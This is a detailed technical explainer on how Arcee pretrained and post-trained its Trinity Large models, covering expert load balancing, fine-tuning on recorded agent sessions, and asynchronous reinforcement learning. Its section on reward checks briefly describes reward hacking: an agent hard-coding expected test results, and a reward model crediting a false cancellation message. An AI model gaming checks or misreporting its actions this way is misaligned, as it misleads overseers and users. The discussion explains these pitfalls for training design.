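The two rules make almost the same change for the badly overloaded expert. SMEBU makes a change one-fiftieth the size for the nearly balanced expert, and that change keeps shrinking as the error does, so the bias can settle.

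The clamp limits how far a large error can move an expert's bias. An expert that every token used would have an error of −63, while an expert that received no tokens would have an error of only +1. A rule proportional to the error would move the first bias 63 times as far as the second, but SMEBU moves them by nearly the same amount. Sirovatka and colleagues had tried a proportional rule without a clamp in preliminary tests, and it evened out the load quickly but later became unstable.

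Momentum dampens noise, which arises because the load also varies with the text in each batch. With β = 0.5 the effect is mild. Half of each correction reaches the bias immediately, a quarter at the next update, an eighth at the one after, and so on. Opposite errors on neighbouring updates therefore partly cancel.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested the idea behind SMEBU, though not SMEBU itself. Hou and Yurtsever compared the sign rule with a proportional one in small models. They switched the training data abruptly halfway through, which is relevant because Arcee's data mix also changed during training. After a switch from books to code, the busiest of 64 experts was on average 80% above its fair share with the sign rule and 40% above with the proportional one. With 16 experts the two rules hardly differed (33% against 30%), so the proportional rule's advantage may well be larger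 at Trinity's 256.

Jin, Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026), in *ID Balancing*, compared the sign rule with a proportional one on much sparser models, which used 3 of 768 experts for each token. The worst MaxVio at any point in training was 211 with the sign rule and 15 with the proportional rule, but the averages over the last thousand updates were 0.73 and 0.69. By this measure, the proportional rule helped mostly by making large corrections to large errors early in training, and SMEBU's clamp prevents corrections that large. Near the end of training, the proportional rule also left the least-used expert in a layer closer to its fair share, 52% short on average instead of 75%.

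In both studies, the models learned about equally well with either rule. The sign rule left the experts less balanced, but it didn't make the loss stall as it had in Arcee's early runs. Neither study found the late instability that Arcee saw with an unclamped rule, but their runs may have been too short to show it. The longest run that Jin and colleagues report used 560 billion tokens, and Trinity's trouble began at around a trillion. SMEBU probably keeps experts in better balance than the sign rule, but there is no good evidence that it rescued the run.

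### A buffer to mix long documents

The team also changed how the data loader filled training sequences just before the third phase, after about 14.5 trillion tokens. Until then, the loader had filled them with one document after another. A code repository of 400,000 tokens would fill about 49 sequences in a row, so parts of a batch could consist almost entirely of one kind of text. Shuffling the documents beforehand doesn't solve this, because each long document still fills consecutive sequences. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that the model was adjusting to these imbalances at one update and having to undo the adjustment at the next.

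Their solution, the Random Sequential Document Buffer, keeps thousands of documents open at once and records how far it has read in each. To fill a sequence, it picks a document at random and continues from where it left off. If the document ends before the sequence is full, it picks another. The model still gets each long document in order, but with pieces of other documents in between, and no text is lost.

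Sirovatka and colleagues measured the effect using batch heterogeneity, which they defined as the highest loss among a batch's microbatches (the small portions that make it up) minus the average. In a small controlled experiment, the buffer reduced heterogeneity by 46% and also improved the training loss. Extreme jumps in the gradients became much rarer. Without the buffer, the team needed batches seven times as large to get heterogeneity equally low.

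In Trinity Large, heterogeneity fell by a factor of 4.2 when the buffer was introduced, and the variance of the loss from one update to the next fell by a factor of 2.4. But the third phase also brought a new data mix, which Sirovatka and colleagues acknowledge makes a direct comparison difficult. The 76% drop in heterogeneity is well above the 46% in the controlled experiment. The new data may explain some of the difference, although the buffer could also work better at scale.

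### What Base could do

Sirovatka and colleagues tested Base on ten standard benchmarks. These are the main results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 82.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version with more answer options | 66.02 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 43.94 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 83.30 |
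| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 65.70 |
| Minerva MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 65.20 |
| MBPP+ | Short Python programs | 88.62 |

Atkins told Interconnects that many of the team's targets had come from the base model of GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model. Sirovatka and colleagues describe Base as competitive with that model, even though Base has fewer active parameters. The scores show that Base has broad knowledge and is strong at basic coding but weaker on difficult science, where guessing would get 25%. None of the ten benchmarks involves calling tools or working through a long session, so they don't show how good an agent Base could become.

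Atkins thinks how well a model responds to RL depends heavily on the last part of pretraining. He told Interconnects that developers of recent open models put a lot of work into "probably" the last 30% of training for this reason. He gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 as examples and called them far more malleable than older models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. After AFM-4.5B, he said, the team concluded that "we definitely need to juice our mid-training quite a bit", meaning these later stages. In Trinity Large, the second and third phases make up 35% of the tokens, close to his figure.

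His evidence is what he saw in other companies' models and in Arcee's own smaller ones. That is useful experience, but the Qwen models differ from Llama 2 in many other ways, including how much text their developers trained them on. DatologyAI also writes that better pretraining data made Arcee's post-training more effective, but it sells such data and describes no experiment. A proper test would give the same RL to two models that differed only in their late pretraining data. Arcee released both TrueBase and Base, so a rough version of this test is possible. But Base also trained on seven trillion more tokens and finished at a lower learning rate, so even if it responded better to RL, that wouldn't show that the choice of data was the reason.

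## Supervised fine-tuning: the examples the model was taught from

Sirovatka and colleagues give the most detailed account of how Arcee fine-tuned Trinity Large, but it is only two paragraphs long and covers Preview. Preview's recipe is therefore the best starting point for understanding Thinking's.

### Where Preview's examples came from

Arcee combined public instruction data with its own examples. People wrote some of the prompts for these examples, and stronger "teacher" models generated synthetic instructions. The team then filtered the results for quality, formatting and length.

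Learning from a teacher's text is a simple form of distillation, the transfer of abilities from one model to another. Arcee also has software for a more elaborate form, DistillKit, which trains a model on the teacher's output probabilities and internal representations, according to AI Engineer's *Lucas Atkins*, a conference profile of Arcee's technology chief. The probabilities carry more information than the text because they include the words the teacher nearly chose. But training on text works with any teacher, even one that developers can reach only through a paid service.

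Sirovatka and colleagues don't name the teachers or give the proportions of the mix. This matters to some of Arcee's customers. A company that refuses to use Chinese models may also want to know whether one generated part of the training data, and the technical report's introduction lists clear data provenance among the things businesses often require.

### Recording whole coding sessions

A large share of the coding examples were recordings of an agent at work. Arcee collected them with harnesses, the programs that run the agent loop around a model. The main harness, an open-source coding agent called OpenCode, ran multi-step coding tasks while the team recorded the edits, tool calls and test outcomes.

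The following invented session shows what such a record might contain. The last column shows which parts the model would learn to produce.

| Step | Content of the record | Written by | Learned as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to fix a bug: splitting $10.00 three ways gives shares that add up to $9.99 | User | No |
| 2 | A call to open the file with the splitting function | Agent | Yes |
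| 3 | The file, in which the function rounds every share down to a whole cent | Software | No |
| 4 | An edit that adds all leftover cents to the last share | Agent | Yes |
| 5 | A command to run the tests | Agent | Yes |
| 6 | Eleven tests pass and one fails: 5 cents split three ways gives 1, 1 and 3, but shares may differ by only one cent | Software | No |
| 7 | An edit that hands out leftover cents one at a time, giving 2, 2 and 1 | Agent | Yes |
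| 8 | A command to run the tests again | Agent | Yes |
| 9 | All twelve tests pass | Software | No |
| 10 | A short summary of the change | Agent | Yes |

A finished answer would contain only the function as it stands after step 7. A model could learn from it what correct code looks like, but not to open the file before changing it, run the tests without being told to, or use a failed test to find a better fix. In the full record, the second edit follows a particular test result, so the model practises choosing an edit that fits the failure.

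Recordings that include mistakes are useful because an agent will make mistakes too. If it had trained only on flawless sessions, its first failed test would put it in a situation none of its examples covered. But the model also learns to imitate the faulty edit at step 4. Developers can exclude such steps from the training signal, or keep only the sessions that end with every test passing. Sirovatka and colleagues don't say whether Arcee did either, or which model did the work inside OpenCode.

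### Which tokens the model learns from

The last column of the table reflects loss masking. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the example, and the mask limits it to certain tokens:

loss = − Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens) / Σ mₜ

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ, and mₜ is 1 for tokens included in the sum and 0 for the rest. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training therefore changes the model most where it gave a low probability to what the agent in the recording did.

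The model still takes in the masked tokens as context, so at step 7 it has the test result but isn't trained to predict it. Without a mask, the model would spend much of its training predicting file contents and test logs. It might also learn to make up a tool's output instead of stopping to wait for it.

Atkins told Interconnects that the team had to add "the proper loss masking" to its training code for Large. He didn't list the masked tokens, so the table follows the usual practice of masking whatever the user or the software wrote.

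### Packing, truncation and the learning rate

Preview's fine-tuning used sequences of 65,536 tokens. Most examples were far shorter, and a 2,000-token example alone would leave 97% of the sequence empty. The team therefore used greedy packing, which adds examples to a sequence until no more fit, and filled the remaining space with padding. The team had converted all the examples to tokens beforehand, so that step didn't delay training.

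Long sequences also use a lot of memory at the model's output. The model scores all 200,192 vocabulary entries at each token, which makes about 13 billion scores for one full sequence, or 26 GB at two bytes each. Arcee used a routine called Cut Cross-Entropy, which computes the loss without storing the whole table of scores.

The learning rate rose linearly to a tenth of its pretraining peak, then fell linearly to zero. If the team kept the same two optimisers, the highest rates were 0.00008 for Muon and 0.00002 for AdamW. Those are twice the final rates of context extension, so the model's weights could again change somewhat faster before the rate fell.

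A low learning rate helps limit catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. Three days before fine-tuning was due to start, an Arcee researcher presented a method that had drastically reduced this problem in an experiment. Atkins told Interconnects that he left the method out because the team hadn't tested it enough.

The team cut longer examples to 64K tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues don't say which part they removed, but software normally keeps the beginning. In that case, a 100,000-token session would lose its last third, which is usually where the agent fixes the remaining failures, checks its work and decides it has finished. If the invented session were cut off after step 6, the model would learn the faulty edit without the correction.

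Preview had no fine-tuning examples of how to act with more than 64K tokens of history. If each step takes 1,500 tokens, including the tool's result, a 64K-token sequence holds about 43 steps. Adding a 1,500-token reasoning trace to each step would reduce that to about 21, so if Arcee kept the limit for Thinking, it would be more of a problem than it was for Preview.

Preview still had some ability beyond 64K, because context extension had trained it on sequences four times as long, and some abilities learned on short sessions probably carry over to longer ones. But context extension used documents and code repositories, which don't show an agent following its instructions after a hundred tool calls. The model had to learn that from reinforcement learning or by generalising from shorter examples.

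The team probably chose 64K partly for convenience. During context extension, it used context parallelism, which splits one sequence among several chips, to divide each 256K sequence into four parts of 64K each. Sirovatka and colleagues confirm that fine-tuning at 64K didn't require this split.

Atkins gave a different account in January, when he told Interconnects that fine-tuning Large had required getting context parallelism to work really well because the team was training on longer sequences. He may have meant context extension, or he may have meant the reasoning model, which was already in training. The second reading would suggest that the reasoning model's examples were longer than 64K. Neither his launch post nor the model card gives a sequence length for Thinking.

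### Why fine-tuning moved into the pretraining code

Arcee pretrained Mini and Nano and extended their context on one cluster, then moved them to the 64 H100 chips it normally used for post-training. Atkins told Interconnects that this caused many problems. He said post-training mixture-of-experts models is frustrating in general, even when it involves only supervised fine-tuning.

He didn't describe the problems in detail, but one likely cause is that general fine-tuning software often handles large numbers of experts inefficiently. Arcee's pretraining code, a heavily modified version of the open-source framework TorchTitan, could already spread Large's experts across chips and keep the chips busy. The team added fine-tuning to that code and ran it on the pretraining cluster. Atkins said adding it was fairly easy, partly because the data preparation happened outside TorchTitan.

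Large would barely have fitted on the old chips anyway. Training commonly needs at least 12 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. That comes to about 4.8 TB for Large, and 64 H100s with 80 GB each have 5.1 TB in total, which leaves very little for processing the training text.

### The 230-billion-token dataset

Atkins put Trinity Large's post-training data at 230 billion tokens, about 46 times the size of Arcee's largest earlier fine-tuning dataset. That earlier dataset had about 5 billion tokens, and Atkins said the team would make about three passes over it. The new dataset is still only 1.4% the size of the pretraining text.

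Atkins didn't name a release, but the figure probably describes the data for the reasoning model. Later in the interview, he said that the team had gone from 20 billion tokens of SFT to 230 billion, and Arcee AI lists 20 billion for Preview.

Figures from another developer support this. The interviewer, Lambert, works on the OLMo models at the research institute Ai2. He told Atkins that 230 billion tokens was about ten times what his team had used for SFT, and that its latest non-reasoning model had used only about 2 billion. Ai2 therefore used roughly ten times as much data for its reasoning model as for its non-reasoning one, close to the ratio between Arcee's two figures. Reasoning traces easily account for such a difference, since a trace of several thousand tokens may precede an answer of a few hundred.

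Arcee does not define either figure. Both may include masked tokens, which can outnumber the tokens the agent wrote in a coding session. They may also count repeated passes over the same examples. The amount of text that Thinking learned to produce could therefore be well below 230 billion tokens.

Arcee simplified its fine-tuning method as the dataset grew. Atkins told Interconnects that the company used to rely on distillation and merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained versions of a model. For Large he went back to "really solid but simple SFT", because it is easier to debug and he wanted to save the more sophisticated work for reinforcement learning.

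He also thought it helped that Arcee had pretrained its own base model. The team knew what data Base had seen in the last stages of pretraining, which helped it decide how much of the 230 billion tokens should be mathematics or code. With another company's base model, Arcee would have had to guess what was missing.

### What Arcee has said about Thinking's examples

Thinking's model card lists tool-calling trajectories, multi-step agent tasks and reasoning chains together, without specifying which of the two stages of post-training used each. The trajectories (recorded sessions like the one in the table) and the reasoning chains (worked solutions with the intermediate thinking written out) would suit supervised fine-tuning. The agent tasks could be more recordings, or tasks the model attempted during reinforcement learning.

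The final dataset may be larger than the 230 billion tokens Atkins mentioned in the January interview, or have a different mix, because Arcee then spent two months working on the SFT and RL pipeline. Atkins doesn't say in the launch post how much of that work went into the examples.

Arcee almost certainly converted its old tool-calling examples or collected new ones to train Thinking. A model writes tool calls in the format it learned in training, and Preview and Thinking use different formats. The model card tells users to extract Preview's calls with a parser called "hermes", which expects each call as a JSON object. For Thinking, the parser is "qwen3_coder", which expects a separate tag for each argument. The newer format suits coding agents because it lets the model write code as it is, whereas JSON requires special codes for every quotation mark and line break in the code.

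Arcee may also have learned from how people used Preview. Atkins writes that feedback from developers and early users helped shape Thinking, but he doesn't say that their sessions became training data. The feedback could have been bug reports that showed the team which kinds of examples to add. In 2026 he argued for training on real sessions. AI Engineer summarises his view that developers should adapt a model to the harness it will run in, and that open systems let them keep records of real use to improve later models. This is general advice, so it isn't evidence that Arcee trained Thinking that way. Atkins and the pretraining lead Varun Singh also discussed the post-training recipe after the release in Ground Zero's video interview *Building Frontier Open Reasoning Models*.

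## Reinforcement learning for tool use and long tasks

Arcee has not published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for Thinking. Sirovatka and colleagues describe Preview's RL stage in one paragraph, which covers the software and the scoring but not the algorithm. The closest documented case is INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Prime Intellect trained with the same software shortly before. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) gives the method and most of the settings. All seven Prime Intellect employees named as authors of Arcee's technical report also worked on the INTELLECT-3 report. Arcee therefore probably started from something close to this method, but it could have changed any part of it.

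### Three programs running at once

The software, prime-rl, divides the work among three programs. The inference service runs copies of the model in vLLM and produces the rollouts. The trainer updates the weights using FSDP2, a method that spreads a large model over many chips. The orchestrator hands out tasks, collects the finished rollouts for the trainer and passes the new weights back to the inference service.

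Prime Intellect first built prime-rl to train its previous model, described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025). Strangers' computers generated the rollouts while trusted machines did the training, so the two jobs had to be separate. Inside a single data centre, the main benefit of separating them is speed. If the two jobs took turns, the chips for one would always be idle while the other ran.

With prime-rl, the trainer and the inference service work at the same time, so the trainer uses slightly old attempts, or rollouts. This is called asynchronous, or off-policy, training. Suppose version 10 of the model has just finished a batch of attempts. While the trainer uses them to make version 11, the inference service starts the next batch, still with version 10. The trainer will then use those attempts by version 10 to improve version 11.

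Waiting is particularly wasteful in agent tasks because some sessions take far longer than others. The orchestrator therefore starts a new rollout whenever one finishes. The inference service also loads new weights while rollouts are under way, so a session may start with one version of the model and finish with a later one. For INTELLECT-3, each update took about 25 minutes this way, and more than twice as long when the service didn't load weights mid-session.

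To keep rollouts from getting too old, Senghaas and colleagues discarded any that more than eight versions of the model had contributed to. At 25 minutes per update, a rollout would exceed this limit after roughly three hours. The limit would tend to remove the longest rollouts, which is a drawback for a developer who wants to train on long tasks.

### One task from prompt to weight update

Preview's environments used verifiers, a library by William Brown of Prime Intellect. A verifiers environment contains a dataset of tasks, code that carries out an attempt, and a rubric with one or more scoring rules. Sirovatka and colleagues don't list the environments, or say whether any of them involved tools. INTELLECT-3 had two in which an agent fixes real bugs from GitHub projects. The bug from the invented fine-tuning session, where $10.00 split three ways comes to $9.99, would go through such an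 environment as follows:

1. The orchestrator picks the task and requests eight attempts. Each one starts with the bug report, a list of tools and a fresh copy of the code in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where a bad command can do no damage.
2. A vLLM worker generates a reasoning trace and a tool call, such as a command to open a file. It also records the probability that the model gave to each token.
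3. The environment's code runs the command in the sandbox and adds the result to the conversation. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model submits its work or reaches a limit, which was 200 turns for INTELLECT-3.
4. The rubric runs the project's tests. In this example, the attempt scores 1 if all twelve pass and 0 if any fail.
5. When all eight attempts have a score, the orchestrator compares them and sends them to the trainer.
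6. The trainer calculates its own probability for every token the model wrote, changes the weights and releases a new version to the vLLM workers.

As in fine-tuning, a mask excludes the tool results, so the trainer reinforces or discourages only text that the model wrote. If the sandbox crashes, INTELLECT-3's environments exclude the whole attempt, because otherwise the model would get a 0 for a hardware problem it didn't cause.

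In a session with many turns, the software has to turn the model's tokens into text to run each tool call. If it then turns that text back into tokens for the trainer, it may split a word differently, and the trainer would score tokens that the model never chose. *T1* (2026), a system for training agents on long terminal tasks, avoids this by giving the trainer only the tokens as originally sampled. For INTELLECT-3, verifiers likewise passed on the token IDs and probabilities straight from vLLM.

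### Eight attempts, two successes

The trainer doesn't use the scores directly. It uses an advantage, which is the attempt's score minus the average score of all attempts at the same task:

Aᵢ = Sᵢ − mean(S)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The trainer makes the tokens in the two successful sessions more likely and those in the other six less likely, with a smaller adjustment for each failure. The table shows how this changes with the number of successes.

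| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard task has a large effect on training, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. A task that the model always or never solves has no effect, so Senghaas and colleagues filtered out attempts at such tasks and stopped sampling tasks that the model had mastered. They also had the model attempt each task 16 times instead of eight. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a task, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time, and 16 will all fail about 44% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning comes first partly because a model that can't yet write a valid tool call would fail every attempt and learn nothing.

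Every token in a session gets the same advantage, so when a session succeeds, the trainer also reinforces any pointless commands or wrong first edits in it. This effect evens out only over many attempts, because useless steps also appear in failed sessions. A single score at the end provides less information about each step as sessions get longer.

The full objective used for INTELLECT-3 combines the advantage with a correction for old attempts:

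objective = (1/N) · Σ M(r) · A

The sum runs over all N tokens that the model wrote in the batch, and r is the importance ratio:

r = probability of the token in the trainer / probability of the token when the inference service generated it

If the inference service gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the updated model in the trainer gives it 0.4, the updated model would write that token twice as often in the same place. The token therefore counts double. This works well for small differences, but a very large ratio would let a few tokens dominate an update. The function M removes them:

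M(r) = r if r is between 0.5 and 5, and 0 otherwise

This method is called IcePop. Senghaas and colleagues also dropped an entire rollout if any of its tokens had a ratio below 0.00001. They found that both an upper and a lower limit were critical, since runs without such protection could crash after several days.

### Tests and reward models

Sirovatka and colleagues preferred rewards that a program can check, and their only example is whether an answer follows a strict format. For prompts without a clear right answer, they used a learned reward model, a second neural network trained on judgements of answer quality to score each response.

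Checkable rewards take little compute and are consistent, but they can be wrong. For INTELLECT-3's mathematics tasks, a program compared the model's final answer with the known solution, and it rejected a noticeable share of correct answers. Suppose three of the eight attempts were right, but the program accepted only two. The third would get an advantage of −0.25 instead of 0.625, so the trainer would discourage a correct solution. Senghaas and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer the program had rejected. This recovers correct answers but can't catch wrong ones that the program accepted.

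A check can also be too narrow. An agent could pass all twelve tests for the money-splitting function by hard-coding the twelve expected results instead of fixing the calculation. A format check is even narrower, because it passes wrong answers that are correctly formatted. These gaps are more serious in RL than in ordinary testing because training reinforces whatever behavior earns the score.

A reward model can score things that no simple program can, such as whether an explanation is clear. But its scores are only predictions of what a person would prefer. It may score long or confident answers too highly, and over thousands of updates, training will push the model toward such answers. The scores then keep rising while the answers stop improving. Agents add another risk. If the reward model is given only the final message, "your subscription has been cancelled" will score well even if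 the cancellation failed, which a check of the customer database would reveal.

Arcee hasn't said how many of Preview's tasks relied on the reward model, or whether Thinking's training used one. Software can often check the end state of an agent task, so checkable rewards would have suited much of Thinking's training.

### How a rounding error changes the importance ratio

Atkins agreed with his interviewer at Interconnects that Trinity Large's extreme sparsity makes RL harder, and Varun Singh explained a likely cause. For the same tokens, the inference engine sometimes picks different experts than the trainer does. The two programs do the same calculation but add up numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. In a dense model, a tiny difference usually stays tiny, but in Trinity it can change which expert is picked fourth when two have nearly equal scores.

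Suppose vLLM gives two experts totals of 0.3001 and 0.3000, while the trainer gives them 0.3000 and 0.3001. The trainer then picks the second expert where vLLM picked the first. That changes the layer's output, which is the input to the next layer, where the two programs may again pick different experts if the totals are close. By the last layer, the probability of the next token can be quite different even though both programs use the same weights.

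The table below uses invented tokens from a single successful attempt with an advantage of 0.75. The last two columns show the advantage multiplied by the ratio, with and without the masking rule from INTELLECT-3.

| | Probability in vLLM | Probability in the trainer | Ratio | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same experts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Swapped, token less likely | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
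| Swapped, token much more likely | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Swapped, token somewhat more likely | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.80 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Without masking, the third token would count more than eight times as much as the first, only because of a rounding error. Masking removes the third token but keeps the fourth, which has nearly twice its proper weight. The ratio doesn't distinguish rounding errors from real changes in the model, so a mask strict enough to remove every error would also discard useful tokens.

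Expert swaps are very common. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse model from Alibaba, answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program and then ran the same text through a second. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Most of these swaps do little harm, but tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two between the two programs were about ten times as common as in a smaller dense Qwen model.

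Trinity Large could be more sensitive than the Qwen model. It uses four routed experts per token where Qwen uses eight, so a swap replaces on average a quarter of the routed experts' output instead of an eighth. ZAYA1-8B uses only one expert per token, and according to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), fixing this mismatch was the most important MoE-specific step in keeping its RL stable. Trinity's shared expert reduces the effect because both programs always use it. Nobody has published a measurement for Trinity.

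Atkins told Interconnects in January that RL on Large hadn't been significantly harder than on Mini and Nano, apart from the difficulty of using so many chips. But Arcee had done relatively little RL on Large by then. Ma and colleagues' unprotected runs on the Qwen model looked fine at first and collapsed after 60 to 120 steps, so a short run might have ended before any trouble started.

### Replaying the router's choices

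Ma and colleagues' solution is Rollout Routing Replay (R3), in which the inference engine records which experts process each token and the trainer reuses them. The trainer still calculates each expert's weight, so the router can continue to be trained. For Trinity Large, the record would contain four expert numbers for each of 54 layers, or 216 bytes per token. A 64K-token session would need about 14 MB, which is easy to store.

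Ma and colleagues compared replay with truncated importance sampling, which caps large ratios (at 2 in their tests) instead of removing the tokens. They tested both methods with GRPO, a standard algorithm that also compares attempts within a group. The table gives the results for a fine-tuned version of the Qwen model with one weight update per batch.

| Method | Best average on four mathematics tests | Collapse |
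|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Replay | 71.8 | None in 180 steps |
| Both | 70.1 | None in 180 steps |

They also tried replay on a coding task with many turns and tool calls, which is closer to what Thinking does. Without replay, training collapsed after about 90 steps, and the model's best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 31.8%. With replay, training stayed stable and the model reached 38.6%. Replay slowed training by only about 3%.

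Later studies found smaller benefits, especially in asynchronous training. In tests for *Relax* (2026), another asynchronous RL system, replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%, but the rewards followed the same path with and without it. The training framework documentation in *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that replay may have only a limited effect in asynchronous RL, where the mismatch has many other causes. *Stale but Stable* (2026) explains that even with replay, the experts' inputs and weights can still differ between the two programs.

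It is less clear whether the trainer should copy the expert choices from old rollouts. If the router has since learned to send a token to a better expert, replay still sends it to the previous one, and the better expert isn't trained on that token. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Router Drift Control* that this distorts the update. They let the trainer choose its own experts, discard the 8% of responses whose use of experts has changed most since the rollout, and use truncated importance sampling.

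In their asynchronous test, also on Qwen3-30B-A3B, this combination averaged 65.4% on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 60.9% for replay and 59.9% for truncated importance sampling alone. With replay, the rewards didn't collapse, but accuracy fell late in training. The comparison is slightly unfair to replay, because Jin and colleagues didn't test it together with truncated importance sampling. They also trained only on mathematics problems, without tools and with the model's thinking mode switched off.

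The best method therefore seems to depend a lot on the set-up. Another example is GSPO, an algorithm that uses one ratio for a whole response. Its rewards collapsed when Senghaas and colleagues tested it on rollouts up to eight versions old, but Ma and colleagues' GSPO run finished without a crash.

Arcee hasn't said whether it used masking, replay or something else. The masking used for INTELLECT-3 was the obvious starting point, and it gives some protection against both old rollouts and swapped experts. The team could also have added replay, which had been public since October 2025, before training Thinking. Replay would have needed some care, because prime-rl changes the weights during a session and the recorded expert choices would come from several versions of the router.

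### From ten environments to a hundred

In January, Atkins told Interconnects that besides the extra month of RL, Arcee was going from ten environments to a hundred. He believed that scaling up like this would bring the biggest gains. He also thought long RL runs were why the Chinese MiniMax and GLM models were more useful than their benchmark scores suggested.

INTELLECT-3 gives this some support. Its rewards and benchmark scores were still rising when training ended, and Senghaas and colleagues expected further gains from more agent environments. But Prime Intellect rents out computing power and runs a public hub for environments, so it benefits when developers believe this.

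A hundred environments was a realistic target, since that hub already had more than 500. But the number of environments is a poor measure of how varied the training was. One of INTELLECT-3's seven environments, for example, contained 29 kinds of logic puzzle. Ten well-built environments with tools would probably help an agent more than a hundred variations on short question-answering. Atkins was also speaking loosely, and may have been describing a longer-term goal rather than a plan for the model released in April.

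Atkins started to call the RL pipeline immature, decided that might be the wrong word, and said there was "definitely a lot more work" that Arcee could do and needed to do. When the interviewer asked about RL with tools, he mentioned models that make a hundred tool calls before they reply and said Trinity was "not there yet". He called this the next major hurdle after the final RL of Trinity Large and found it intimidating.

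INTELLECT-3's settings illustrate the technical difficulty of training on long tasks. Its environments allowed 200 turns but limited each rollout to 65,536 tokens. A rollout with 100 tool calls would have room for an average of about 655 tokens per call, including the reasoning before it and the result after it. A single source file can be longer than that. Arcee would have needed either much longer rollouts, which take more time to generate and more memory to train on, or a way to shorten the history during a session. Senghaas and colleagues, too, listed agents for very long tasks as future work.

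In the much more confident launch post of 1 April, Atkins calls Thinking far better than Preview across long agent runs. The two months of work on Thinking covered fine-tuning and RL, so the extra RL may have taken longer than the planned month. He doesn't give the number of environments, the length of the rollouts or the number of tool calls in a typical training session.

Atkins's January and April statements are consistent. Preview had only light post-training, so a model could be far better than Preview at long runs and still struggle with a hundred calls. The around-the-clock agents Arcee had in mind may also be doing hundreds of short jobs, like the subscription request, rather than one very long one. If Arcee kept to the order Atkins gave in January, training on hundred-call sessions would have come after Thinking. Arcee could have done that work earlier, but it doesn't claim so in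 the launch post. Some weeks after the release, NVIDIA wrote that Arcee was still improving its RL pipeline to make agents more reliable and strengthen their reasoning over long tasks.

### prime-rl or NeMo

NVIDIA's case study is the only source that names software for Thinking's post-training, and its summary credits the NeMo libraries without specifying which tools. According to the more detailed part of the case study, Arcee used NeMo Data Designer to prepare pretraining data and NeMo RL for RL on Nano and Mini, but neither statement is about Thinking.

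Arcee may have switched from prime-rl to NeMo RL between January and April. It had used NeMo RL on the smaller models, and it had to set up the system again anyway because it ran Thinking's post-training on different chips from Preview's. But NVIDIA's case study, which promotes the company's products, mentions only the two small models in the passage that names NeMo RL. If the library had also trained Arcee's most important model, NVIDIA would have had good reason to say so there.

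The same page quotes Johannes Hagemann, Prime Intellect's technology chief, praising Arcee as a partner in "open models, compute, and RL". This is consistent with Arcee continuing to use prime-rl, but he may have been referring only to Preview. The launch post doesn't credit either product, and it names NVIDIA's Dynamo only as part of the system that serves the finished model to users.

Most likely, Thinking's RL ran mainly on prime-rl, and NeMo tools helped with another part of post-training, such as preparing data. The summary may also have mixed Arcee's work on the small models with its work on the large one. According to the case study's closing section, Arcee's continuing work on RL for its large models includes NeMo, so later versions of Trinity Large may well use it even if Thinking didn't.

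## Why the model's reasoning must stay in the conversation history

Trinity-Large-Thinking keeps no memory between requests, so at each pass through the agent loop, the software must send a history that includes the reasoning traces from earlier passes. Developers can easily miss this because many older models discarded old reasoning to save tokens. vLLM's *Trinity-Large-Thinking Usage Guide* describes sending the reasoning back as the most important integration requirement specific to Trinity.

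### One response, three fields

The model writes each response as a single run of text containing a reasoning trace, a closing tag, any words for the user, and any tool calls. Two parsers in vLLM then split this text. The reasoning parser moves everything before the closing tag into a separate field. The tool-call parser extracts any calls from the rest into a structured list, and the remaining text becomes the visible content.

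Arcee AI's model card includes an example of a flight search. The reasoning field contains a plan to work out the date of next Tuesday, search for flights from San Francisco to New York and filter for fares under $300. The content field contains only a line break, and the tool-call field contains a search for 7 April 2026 with a maximum price of 300.

For the next request, the chat template, a small program supplied with the weights, reverses this division by turning the list of messages back into one text for the model. For every past reply, however old, Arcee AI's *chat template.jinja* writes the reasoning trace between its tags, followed by the visible content and the tool calls. It also ends each prompt with an opening reasoning tag, so the model always starts its reply with reasoning. The template has no setting to turn this off.

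### The subscription request, with and without the reasoning

In the card's subscription example, the model first replies with a trace and a call to the lookup tool. The client, the program that runs the agent loop, adds this reply and the lookup result to the history. The table shows the prompt that the template then builds for the second request.

| Part of the prompt | If the client returns the reasoning | If the client drops it |
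|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Act as a customer service agent; definitions of two tools | Same |
| Customer's message | Wants to cancel; gives an email address | Same |
| Model's first reply | Tagged reasoning trace, then the lookup call | Lookup call only |
| Lookup result | Customer C2001, Jane Doe, active Premium plan | Same |
| Start of the new reply | Opening reasoning tag | Same |

When its earlier reasoning is kept in the history, the model should write a new trace, close it and call the cancellation tool for C2001. The session then ends with the confirmation to the customer.

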